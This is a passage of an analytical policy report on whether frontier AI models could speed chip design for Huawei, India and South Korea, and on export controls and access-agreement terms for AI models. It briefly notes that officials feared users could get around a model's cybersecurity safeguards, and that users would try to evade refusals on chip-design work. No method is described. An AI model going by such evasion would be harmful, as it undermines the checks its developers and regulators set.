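| 1.334 (CAKE) | 35.3% | 38.7% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 54.5% |

Neither published average is enough to reach 40%. Reaching it would require kernels to run 1.7 times as fast if they account for 60% of the running time, or about 1.4 times as fast if they account for 90%. The published averages also count every operation equally, but a real model spends much more time on some than others. In an *AscendGYM* example, a kernel that adds two sets of numbers and rescales the result takes 8.77% of a small Qwen model's computing time, so doubling its speed would reduce the total by only 4.4%.

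Each further improvement in utilisation is also worth less. Going from 40% to 50% adds 25% to the work done, and going from 50% to 60% adds 20%. In most tasks, utilisation can't get close to 100% because memory is too slow to keep the arithmetic units busy. In 63% of Gao and colleagues' test cases, data movement rather than arithmetic sets the theoretical limit. Even a perfect kernel for one of these cases would leave arithmetic units idle, and only a chip with faster memory could change that.

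Huawei also has to repeat some of the work for each generation. The 950 can keep data in registers (tiny stores beside the arithmetic units) in a way the 910 series can't, so kernels written for the 910 need changes to take full advantage of this. AI makes these changes easier, and a recipient that releases a new chip every year would benefit every year, although restoring the old level of utilisation on a new chip is different from raising it.

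### Open-weight models and the frontier

Open-weight models can already do much of the simpler work, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash did for Qiu and colleagues. Researchers can also train models specifically for the task. Gao and colleagues cite AscendKernelGen, which raised the share of moderately difficult kernels that compiled within ten attempts from 0% to 95.5%, though kernels that compile can still be incorrect.

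Most of these gains came from information about Ascend and feedback from real chips. Huawei has both, and a frontier model trained on little Ascend C code would need them too. The results of *KernelBench-Verified* also suggest this, since they were disappointing even on Nvidia's chips, which have many public examples.

Frontier models could still help with the hardest kernels, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash often failed and CAKE was slower than the baseline. Writing these kernels takes long experiments and careful reasoning about hardware, and frontier models had a large lead over Chinese ones in that kind of work on the hidden circuits of *ChiProgramBench*. Finding faults across a large serving program, as Yu had to do, is also closer to what the strongest coding agents do well. CAKE doesn't settle whether frontier models would help, because Pan and colleagues identify a model behind their examples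 only as "FrontierModel-A", which could be Chinese or American.

To illustrate what an agreement might add, suppose kernels take 60% of the running time, and open-weight models can make them 1.2 times as fast and frontier models 1.5 times. If utilisation starts at 30%, open-weight models would raise it to 33.3% and frontier models to 37.5%. The recipient's chips could then do 12.5% more work with frontier access than with open-weight models alone. No published result establishes either speed-up for a whole model on Ascend, but Huawei could measure both by running CAKE with each kind of model and timing complete models instead of single kernels.

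## India's accelerator programme, where foreign foundries are open

Indian designers can have their chips made by TSMC, while Huawei increasingly depends on SMIC for its processors. India's government hopes to have a domestic accelerator in use by about 2030. Frontier models could help small Indian teams with verification and software. They would help much less with the cost of manufacturing or the lack of customers, and the chips would still be made in a foreign factory.

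### C-DAC's planned chip

The chip's main designer is the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a research institute under India's electronics ministry. Mint's *Inside India’s quest to build a sovereign AI chip* (2026), which relies mostly on unnamed officials, reports that C-DAC began assembling a team of nearly 30 engineers in late 2024. The project's target budget is $200 million over five financial years. Two officials say the chip will use a 2 nm process, a generation ahead of the one used for Nvidia's Rubin. It will also use RISC-V, so C-DAC won't need an Arm licence for the processor cores.

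Mint reports no speed target beyond an ambition to match Nvidia's GPUs. It likens the planned chip to those of Groq, a Californian company whose accelerators run trained models quickly on little energy. Groq's first chips kept all their data on the processor itself and used no HBM. C-DAC could avoid waiting for HBM by copying this design, but each such chip holds so little data that a large model needs hundreds of them.

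India founded C-DAC in 1988, after the United States refused to sell it a supercomputer. The institute had its own machine, the Param 8000, by 1991, though the processors came from a British company, Inmos. India's accelerator has a similar history. In January 2025 the United States announced a rule limiting GPU exports to many countries, and Mint puts India's limit at 50,000 a year. The United States withdrew the rule in May. The rule can't be the only motive for the accelerator, because Indian officials had started discussing a chip a few months before it was announced, but an unnamed C-DAC official called the rule a "wake-up call" in Outlook Business' *India Fast‑Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch*.

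Officials have given different target dates. In March 2025 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised an Indian GPU within three to four years, according to News On AIR's *Indigenous GPU at the lowest cost to be developed* (2025). That December, the Ministry of Science and Technology told parliament only that the government was considering an Indian processor for its supercomputers (*Indigenous Initiatives for Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Specific Supercomputers*, 2025). The officials cited by Mint expect a production-ready accelerator in 2029 and first use by 2030. In November 2026 S. Krishnan, the electronics ministry's top civil servant, said that an Indian GPU would take about 24 months. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* notes that he named no designer or manufacturer, so he may have meant a different project.

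Mint also reports that C-DAC's first designs had entered trial manufacturing by August 2026. These are more likely to be test versions of parts of the chip than a complete 2 nm accelerator. It would be surprising if 30 people had finished one in under two years, and Krishnan was still describing an Indian GPU as an intention three months later.

### Shared software and small subsidies

India's government pays for chip design software (EDA tools) that universities and small companies could not afford. By August 2026 it had supplied these tools to 320 academic institutions and approved 105 start-ups and other small firms for access, according to Press Information Bureau's *Semiconductor and AI Revolution* (2026), a government summary. More than 68,000 students had received training, and 75 institutions had taped out 211 chips. The summary separately mentions seven fabricated chips, some on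 processes as advanced as 12 nm. These projects are useful practice, but a student chip can be tiny, so the number of chips is weak evidence of India's ability to design an accelerator.

Semicon 2.0, the programme's next phase, has about $13.4 billion at the exchange rate Mint uses. According to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0*, that money must cover chip design as well as factories, machines, materials, packaging, research and training. The India Semiconductor Mission, which runs the programme, will give small design companies shared access to EDA tools, licensed design blocks and test production runs. It also offers seed funding for up to half a project's cost, capped at about $1.6 million, and provides larger sums as equity on terms similar to those of private investors. Once a chip is on sale, the government pays the designer 9% of net sales for five years, up to about $3.2 million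 per application. A company would reach that cap after selling about 1,750 accelerators at $20,000 each.

These sums would help a start-up designing a chip for a smart meter or a camera, but an accelerator costs far more. Dheemanth Nagaraj, who runs the Bangalore start-up Agrani Labs, says a state-of-the-art chip can require about $200 million before it earns anything, according to Indian Defense News' *Agrani Labs Targets 2028 Debut With Indigenous AI GPU To Challenge Nvidia* (2026). Agrani plans to launch a data-centre GPU in 2028. It has about 100 employees and raised $8 million in seed funding this year. Even if AI halved the chip's cost to $100 million, that round would cover only 8% of it.

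### Architects and verification engineers

C-DAC has designed working processors, but they are much simpler. Its Dhruv64 has two cores and runs at 1 GHz, according to Press Information Bureau's *DHRUV64* (2025), and Mint reports that it uses a 28 nm process. In September 2026, students at IIT Delhi demonstrated what they call India's first working micro-GPU. ETV Bharat's *IIT Delhi Researchers Build India's First Indigenous Micro GPU* (2026) describes it running on a small FPGA and suggests uses such as e-rickshaw dashboards. A frontier model could help a great deal with designs of this size, since agents have already laid out small processors with little human involvement.

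Moving from there to a 2 nm accelerator requires architects who have designed large chips before. Verkor's engineers concluded that these architects remain critical even with an agent, and tests of architectural judgement gave uneven results. Many experienced Indian designers work for foreign companies, so recruiting them may help the programme more than a better model would. Agrani's founders, for example, came from Intel and AMD.

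A team of 30 may be less of a limitation than it looks, because from late 2024 to mid-2029 it would put in about 135 engineer-years. OpenAI's team averaged under 100 people over 16 months, or at most 133 engineer-years. But Broadcom's engineers did most of the layout for OpenAI, and C-DAC would have to hire a similar partner or do that work itself.

A model could help most with verification. India has thousands of newly trained engineers who can run a simulator but have never debugged a large chip, and a model can explain a failure or write the next test. But India's shared EDA scheme depends on contracts with software vendors, and those contracts might not cover hundreds of agents running overnight.

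### Licensed blocks, masks and payroll

An accelerator needs many circuits that designers prefer to buy, such as memory controllers and high-speed links to other chips. RISC-V replaces only the processor core. Under Semicon 2.0, India plans to develop its own blocks for computing, memory and networking, and an AI model could write much of the digital code. But high-speed links also contain analog circuits, and customers want evidence that these work on the exact process they will use. Getting this evidence requires test chips and months of waiting, even if the model produces the first design quickly.

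C-DAC's budget of $200 million looks small for a 2 nm chip. The consultancy IBS's cost estimate is $257 million even without software and verification, which is more than C-DAC's whole budget. That estimate may be far too high, but $200 million probably isn't enough for a chip as large and complex as Nvidia's.

Salaries are a small part of that budget. If each of C-DAC's 30 engineers costs $100,000 a year, five years of work costs $15 million, and an AI system that halved the labour would save $7.5 million. Frontier models would save C-DAC more by finding one serious bug before tape-out, which would avoid another production run, than by replacing half the team.

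### Software and customers

An Indian accelerator will also need a compiler and kernels. Agrani is writing its own compiler and system software alongside the hardware. OpenAI's models wrote many of the kernels for Jalapeño, the company's first chip, within months, so this work suits a frontier model well. C-DAC's engineers, like OpenAI's, could explain the hardware to the model and change an awkward feature in the next version.

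Finding customers is harder, and C-DAC's chip may never go on general sale. According to Mint, its likely users are universities, research projects and public services. The government already subsidises computing for such users through a scheme that had more than 45,000 GPUs in June 2026. By August, 237 projects had accounted for 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to the Press Information Bureau. Running continuously, 45,000 GPUs would provide that many hours in under nine days. The 9.3 million total may exclude the largest model-building projects, and many of the GPUs had only recently joined the scheme. But it suggests public demand could be too small to support a new chip every year.

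If C-DAC makes only 10,000 accelerators, its $200 million budget adds $20,000 to the cost of each, as much as Epoch AI assumes Huawei charges for a whole Ascend 950DT. At 50,000 chips, it adds $4,000. A government can accept the added cost for security, but a private data centre probably won't.

### What frontier access would add

Indian Defense News reports that Nagaraj believes AI-assisted tools let smaller teams design more sophisticated chips. He has good reason to look for ways to do more with fewer engineers, but he also has reason to tell investors that a small company can compete with Nvidia. The report is evidence that Indian designers expect AI to help, but it doesn't name a tool or measure how much work the tools save.

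A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much time AI could save C-DAC. Suppose the chip is ready for production in May 2029, 33 months after the reported trial manufacturing, and needs two more manufactured versions first. At six months per version, fabrication, packaging and testing take 12 months, which leaves 21 for engineering. If AI halved the engineering time, C-DAC would finish about ten months sooner, in mid-2028. If the chip needed three more versions instead of two, the saving would fall to about seven months.

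India can already buy much of this help, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell their services there. An international agreement would add only the models or terms that ordinary Indian customers can't get, so its effect on India's chip design could be small even if frontier models are very useful.

The India Semiconductor Mission requires the design files of the commercial chips it supports to remain in India. Read literally, this rule would prevent a company from sending its RTL to a model hosted abroad. It would also prevent the company from sending a layout to TSMC, so the government must intend some exceptions. An agreement to host a frontier model in India would avoid the problem, and might be worth more to Indian designers than cheaper access to the same model.

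### South Korea's stronger position

South Korea has more of its own chip industry than India, and two of its start-ups, FuriosaAI and Rebellions, already have working data-centre accelerators. TSMC makes FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, which uses HBM from SK Hynix, while Rebellions has used Samsung's foundry. Korean designers can therefore get advanced wafers and memory at home, though the Korean factories still use ASML's machines and American tools.

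Frontier access might weaken compute leverage more in South Korea than in India, because Korean companies have experienced engineers who can use it and a domestic foundry to make the chips they design. Japan is somewhere in between. It has chip design companies such as Socionext, and its new foundry, Rapidus, aims to begin 2 nm production in 2027 and is developing AI tools to help customers design for its process. If Rapidus succeeds, India would have another foundry to choose from.

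### From Nvidia to the foundry

India's first large chip factory won't be able to make a competitive accelerator. Tata Electronics is building it in Gujarat for 28 to 110 nm processes, with a planned capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The head of the India Semiconductor Mission expects the older processes to reach commercial production by 2028 and 28 nm by 2029, according to Electronics For You's *Nodes Above 28nm Should Enter Commercial Production By 2028*. Outlook Business' *India's Semiconductor Output to Meet Only a Fraction of 2030 Demand* (2025) reports Krishnan as saying that even at peak production, Indian factories will meet only a small fraction of the country's chip demand in 2030.

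C-DAC's earlier plan for a supercomputer processor, AUM, shows how many foreign companies an Indian design can involve. MosChip (2024), an Indian partner in the project, announced that AUM would use cores from Arm, design work from Socionext and TSMC's 5 nm process. The table compares India's options for accelerators.

| What India needs | Buying from Nvidia | Indian 2 nm design | Indian 28 nm design |
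|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | C-DAC or a start-up | C-DAC or a start-up |
| Design software | Nvidia's concern | Mostly American | Mostly American |
| Wafers | Nvidia orders them | TSMC or another foreign foundry | Tata, from about 2029 |
| HBM and packaging | Nvidia orders them | Foreign, unless the chip avoids HBM | Probably ordinary memory and packaging |
| Factory machines | Foundry's concern | Foundry's concern | ASML and other foreign makers |

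If India had its own 2 nm design, it would need Nvidia less but would have to deal directly with suppliers that Nvidia now manages. Nvidia is one of the largest buyers of TSMC's wafers and packaging, and C-DAC would be a very small one, so in a shortage an Indian accelerator could wait longer to be made than an Nvidia chip bound for India.

A limit on Nvidia's exports, like the one announced in 2025, would no longer stop India from getting new accelerators. The United States would also have to restrict the foundry, which it can already do under its licensing rules of November 2026. India's membership of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip supply, makes a cut-off less likely. If one happened, India would keep the accelerators it had already received but could not replace them.

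Frontier models might make it easier to change foundries. Moving a design to another company's process requires new layout, new timing checks and often new licensed blocks. Agents can do some of that work, as Hsu's agents did for a small processor. If models made this quick for large chips, a single foundry would have less power over India. A coalition would lose much less of its power, because every foundry that India could use for a 2 nm chip is in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States or Japan.

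With the 28 nm option, India would not need foreign foundries, but its chips would be much slower. Google's first TPU, a 28 nm chip from 2015, did 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about a twentieth of what an H100 does. A 28 nm chip with a modern architecture would be faster, and frontier models might help design one. Such chips could keep some public services running during a cut-off, but India would need far more of them, and far more electricity, to match the accelerators it could no longer buy.

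## Rules on model access and on help with chip-making

Indian chip designers can already buy the models that American developers refuse to sell in China. An access agreement with China would therefore have to loosen existing rules, while one with India could only add new ones. The existing rules cover espionage, weapons and cyberattacks, but barely cover the use of models to design circuits. A supplier wanting to limit this use would have to write its own terms, and all the obvious ones have serious weaknesses.

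### Whom the developers refuse

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed a gap in the company's terms. Anthropic already refused customers in China, but a Chinese company could buy access through a subsidiary elsewhere. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from an unsupported region, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a region.

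Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force companies to share data or work with the intelligence services, so a subsidiary's products could serve the Chinese military. It also worries that these companies could distil its models and compete with American and allied firms. Anthropic does not cite chip design as a reason, although it calls for strong export controls in the same announcement.

OpenAI's ChatGPT was already unavailable in China before Anthropic's rule, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) therefore goes too far in describing the rule as the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Google doesn't offer its Gemini models to developers in mainland China either. Anthropic's ownership test was new, and it is unclear whether OpenAI or Google applies a similar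 one.

Chinese companies have still found ways to use American models. The House Select Committee on the CCP says they can reach the models through foreign-hosted services and cloud platforms, and Anthropic has complained of fraudulent accounts. The public complaints are mostly about distillation, and none seems to describe a Chinese company using an American model to design a chip. The lack of such complaints is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because developers look for bulk copying and would not notice a few engineers asking about timing errors.

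### What Americans may not do for Chinese chip factories

US law restricts help with chip-making as well as exports of chips and machines. The main provision is section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, which applies to American companies as well as individuals. The details below come from the August 2026 version in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

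The restriction is very broad for weapons and military intelligence. An American needs a licence to perform "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may help a military-intelligence user in China. This would presumably include providing paid access to an AI model.

The restriction on chip-making is narrower because it depends on specific items. An American needs a licence to ship, transmit or service an item, or to facilitate a shipment, if they know the item will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" means 16/14 nm or finer. The government normally refuses such licences. The restriction covers only items that are "not subject to the EAR", such as a machine made entirely abroad, because other sections control American items.

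The chip-making restriction does not cover clerical work, published information or the results of fundamental research. It also excludes packaging and testing, as long as they don't change the chip's technology level. An American could therefore apparently help Huawei reduce its packaging losses without breaching this part of the rule.

### When an answer might need a licence

If a Chinese chip engineer pays for an American model and asks it a technical question, section 744.6 might apply, depending on where the engineer works and what the question is.

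The chip-making restriction probably doesn't cover a circuit designer at a company without a factory, because it applies only to items for use at facilities that produce advanced chips.

The rules are harder to apply to a process engineer at one of SMIC's advanced factories. If the model explains how plasma etching works, the explanation is in any textbook, so it counts as published information. If the engineer uploads confidential measurements and the model works out a new recipe, that recipe is unpublished. A maintenance engineer might ask how to repair an etching machine. The rule covers servicing, but it is unclear whether that includes a model advising the person who does the repair.

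American models usually run on American servers, so a reply, if it counts as technology at all, is probably subject to the EAR once it leaves the United States. Section 744.6 would then matter less to the developer than the companion rule for American items and the controls on technology for making accelerators.

Just Security, an American legal website, argues that AI outputs can be controlled technology. The EAR definition covers information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, whether a person or a model wrote it. On that reading, a model's answer to the circuit designer might need a licence if it gave detailed, unpublished instructions for a powerful accelerator, but would not if it only helped with an ordinary Verilog error.

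Just Security also complains that the agencies have given no authoritative guidance on AI outputs. The nearest official statements, from BIS, the US export control agency, deal with other questions:

- BIS explained in 2022 that the restriction on Americans does not extend to development or production work that isn't directly related to supplying or servicing specific items for advanced Chinese factories, according to a summary in the National Law Review. That suggests general advice is allowed.
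- BIS advised cloud companies that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice. A model service does send the user something, so the same reasoning may not protect it.
- BIS has warned companies that they may need a licence to help train certain AI models. Mondaq explains that the warning concerns models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It does not cover a customer who asks a finished model about chips.

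The restrictions also apply only if the American company knows what the customer is doing. A developer that serves a front company may not know, although BIS expects firms to check public information and statements from the customer.

An American developer could probably answer routine chip design questions lawfully, but giving an advanced factory detailed help with its manufacturing process would be legally risky. The issue rarely comes up now because the main developers don't knowingly serve Chinese customers. Under an access agreement with China it would come up every day, so the agreement would need an explicit licence or exemption.

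### Control of access in 2026

Until 2026, the US government had tried to control only the weights of advanced models, the files that contain their parameters. On 12 June that year, the Commerce Department extended control to the use of running models. Its letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could use two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that this included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

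According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials worried that users could get around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. That would have made little sense if the government had been worried about chip design, since the even older Opus 4.6 had already helped Hsu plan a small processor.

The department based its letter partly on a law about emerging technologies and partly on the EAR's military-intelligence provisions. According to Mondaq, the letter was novel both in claiming to control a model and in treating access as an export, so a court might have disagreed. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards.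 But National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported in July that only approved American institutions could use Mythos 5. The legal basis for continuing that limit is unclear.

The department never published the order in the Federal Register. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned at the G7 summit that such an off switch would harm American AI companies and the economies that build on their products. A recipient that saw this happen would have reason to finish its most urgent chip work early and keep an open-weight model ready.

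The November 2026 rule instead concerns access to chips. BIS (2026) presents it as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip controls. Holland & Knight report that it also removes the control on model weights left over from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The US government had already said it would not enforce that rule.

The new rule could still affect model services indirectly. According to The National Law Review, it requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define remote access, but the term usually means renting chips in another company's data centre. A customer who sends questions to a model doesn't rent chips in that sense, but the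 rule also covers indirect access to computing power. A service for all of China's engineers would need far more than 760 H100s, so its operator would want BIS to clarify first whether the rule applies.

Congress may go further. The House Select Committee on the CCP recommends treating remote access to "controlled compute or model capability" as equivalent to an export. If that became law, it would settle most of the doubt about whether a model's answers to Chinese engineers need a licence, by requiring one.

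### Three terms an agreement could contain

An agreement could exclude chip companies, forbid anyone to use the models for chip design, or allow chip design if users report it. The provider would have to enforce any of these rules using the information it can see, which normally includes the customer's name and payment details, the amount of use, and the text and files sent to and from the model. Some business contracts limit what the provider may keep or read.

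| Term | What the provider must find out | Main way around it | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude chip companies | Who the customer is and who owns it | Contractors, universities, front companies | All use of the models, even for office work |
| Forbid chip design | What each request is for | Disguised or divided work | Student projects, simple chips, some ordinary software |
| Allow it with reporting | Who has registered and how much they use | Unregistered projects | Confidentiality |

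Excluding companies is the easiest rule to administer, because a provider can check a name and an owner without reading any code. Anthropic's ownership test could serve as a template. But front companies got past TSMC's checks to order dies for Huawei, and a foundry has far fewer customers to check than a model provider does. Exclusion would also cut an organization off from the models for all its work, including work unrelated to chips. Huawei makes phones and network equipment, and C-DAC, the institute designing India's accelerator, does many other kinds of computing research. Yet an engineer at either could still ask questions from a personal account.

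A ban on chip design would let these organisations keep using the model for other work, but the provider would have to recognise chip design. Verilog is easy to spot because it looks unlike most other languages, but much chip-design work is harder to identify. OpenAI's engineers wrote circuits for their first chip in a language close to ordinary programming languages, and engineers run Empyrean's layout platform with Python scripts. Even Verilog code doesn't show what a chip is for, because the same array of multipliers could go into a camera or an accelerator. A team could also split a large design into small modules and submit each from a different account.

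Automatic screening would produce many false alarms because so few users design accelerators. Let p be the share of users who do, s the share of them that a detector catches, and f the share of other users it flags by mistake. The share of flagged users who really design accelerators is

p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a recipient has a million users, 500 of whom design accelerators. A detector that catches 90% of those designers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,400 people, only 450 of them (4%) correctly. Someone would have to investigate the other 10,000 or cut them off. Many would be students or designers of simple chips, like the thousands that India is training.

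The agreement would also have to define chip design, including whether the term covers kernels. Kernels look like ordinary programs, and better ones could help a sanctioned state sooner than any new circuit. Anthropic told the Commerce Department in 2025 that America's advantage in chip software was "less durable and harder to protect" than its advantage in hardware. A ban would have to include kernels to block the quickest benefit, but it would then affect anyone who works on making AI models run faster. Users would also try to get around the model's refusals, as officials feared they could with Fable 5's safeguards.

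Under a reporting rule, a chip company would register each accelerator project, and the provider would tell the other parties to the agreement how heavily the project used the models. This wouldn't slow the work down, but it would give the states that control chip supply a better idea of what the recipient was designing, and they could respond by adjusting the supply of wafers or memory. Reporting might also reveal heavy use by an unregistered chip company, but that could look much like a software company running hundreds of agents overnight.

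Honest users would lose some secrecy, which is a serious problem for a chip company because a rival or a foreign government could learn from the reports that a new accelerator was coming. Reporting only the project's name and total use would protect the design, but a state that treats its accelerator as a security matter might still object to disclosing that much.

The best of the three terms depends on where the recipient's chips are made. If it relies on foreign foundries, reporting seems sufficient, because the foundry will see the finished layout before it makes any chips. According to Holland & Knight, the American foundry rules already distinguish "approved" and "authorized" designers from all others. A model provider could use the same categories. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes limits on foundries that would still apply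 whatever help the designer had received. A sanctioned state manufactures at home, so no foreign foundry would check the design. Excluding its chip companies is then the only term that would withhold much help, though a determined company could still get some through third parties.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

All three terms may matter little if chip designers can do the same work with an open-weight model. In May 2026, US government evaluators put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review. In July they judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has since topped a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which suggests a shorter lag for some tasks.

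The lag limits how much time a restriction can gain. Suppose a state with frontier access would finish a certain accelerator at time T, and open-weight models are L months behind. Without access, the state could simply wait L months and then do the same work with open-weight models that had caught up. It would therefore finish by

T + L

at the latest, and probably sooner, because it could start straight away with weaker models. If L is eight months, withholding access delays the accelerator by at most eight months. The delay doesn't grow with each new generation as long as the lag stays the same.

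But a lag measured on general tasks may be wrong for hardware. Fu and colleagues tested models on circuit-writing in February and March 2026, and the best open-weight model scored 63.0 out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o, first released in May 2024, scored 68.0. By that measure, open-weight models were almost two years behind. The estimate is rough because scores on this test don't rise steadily with release dates. OpenAI's later GPT-5 scored only 50.5.

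The models in that test worked without tools. Fu and colleagues found that open-weight models often left out a required outer module or used code that works in simulation but not in a circuit. Design software catches such mistakes at once, and an agent could then correct them. But these mistakes affected fewer than 1% of all attempts, so they explain little of the gap. Most of the gap must come from circuits that gave wrong results or were larger or slower than an expert's.

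Later tests that gave the models tools had mixed results. An open-weight DeepSeek model kept up with GPT-5.6 Terra at writing RTL from a specification in *BEHAVE*, but fell far behind GPT-6 Astra on the hidden circuits in *ChiProgramBench*. The objection is therefore strong for routine RTL but much weaker for long, difficult design work, where nobody has measured how many months open-weight models lag behind.

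Open-weight models also have practical drawbacks. The recipient needs accelerators to run them, and a sanctioned state has too few, whereas a frontier service runs on the supplier's chips. Companies outside China may also hesitate to use Chinese models. National Law Review warns that firms subject to US export rules can face legal risks in dealing with these models, and an Indian chip designer that depends on American design software may not want to take that risk.

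These drawbacks would not stop a company that had no other choice. If an agreement forbade it to design chips with a frontier model, it could move the work to an open-weight model on its own servers, where the supplier could not see it. A ban would delay the company by at most the time that open-weight models lag behind frontier models, and the supplier would lose whatever it could have learned from reports.
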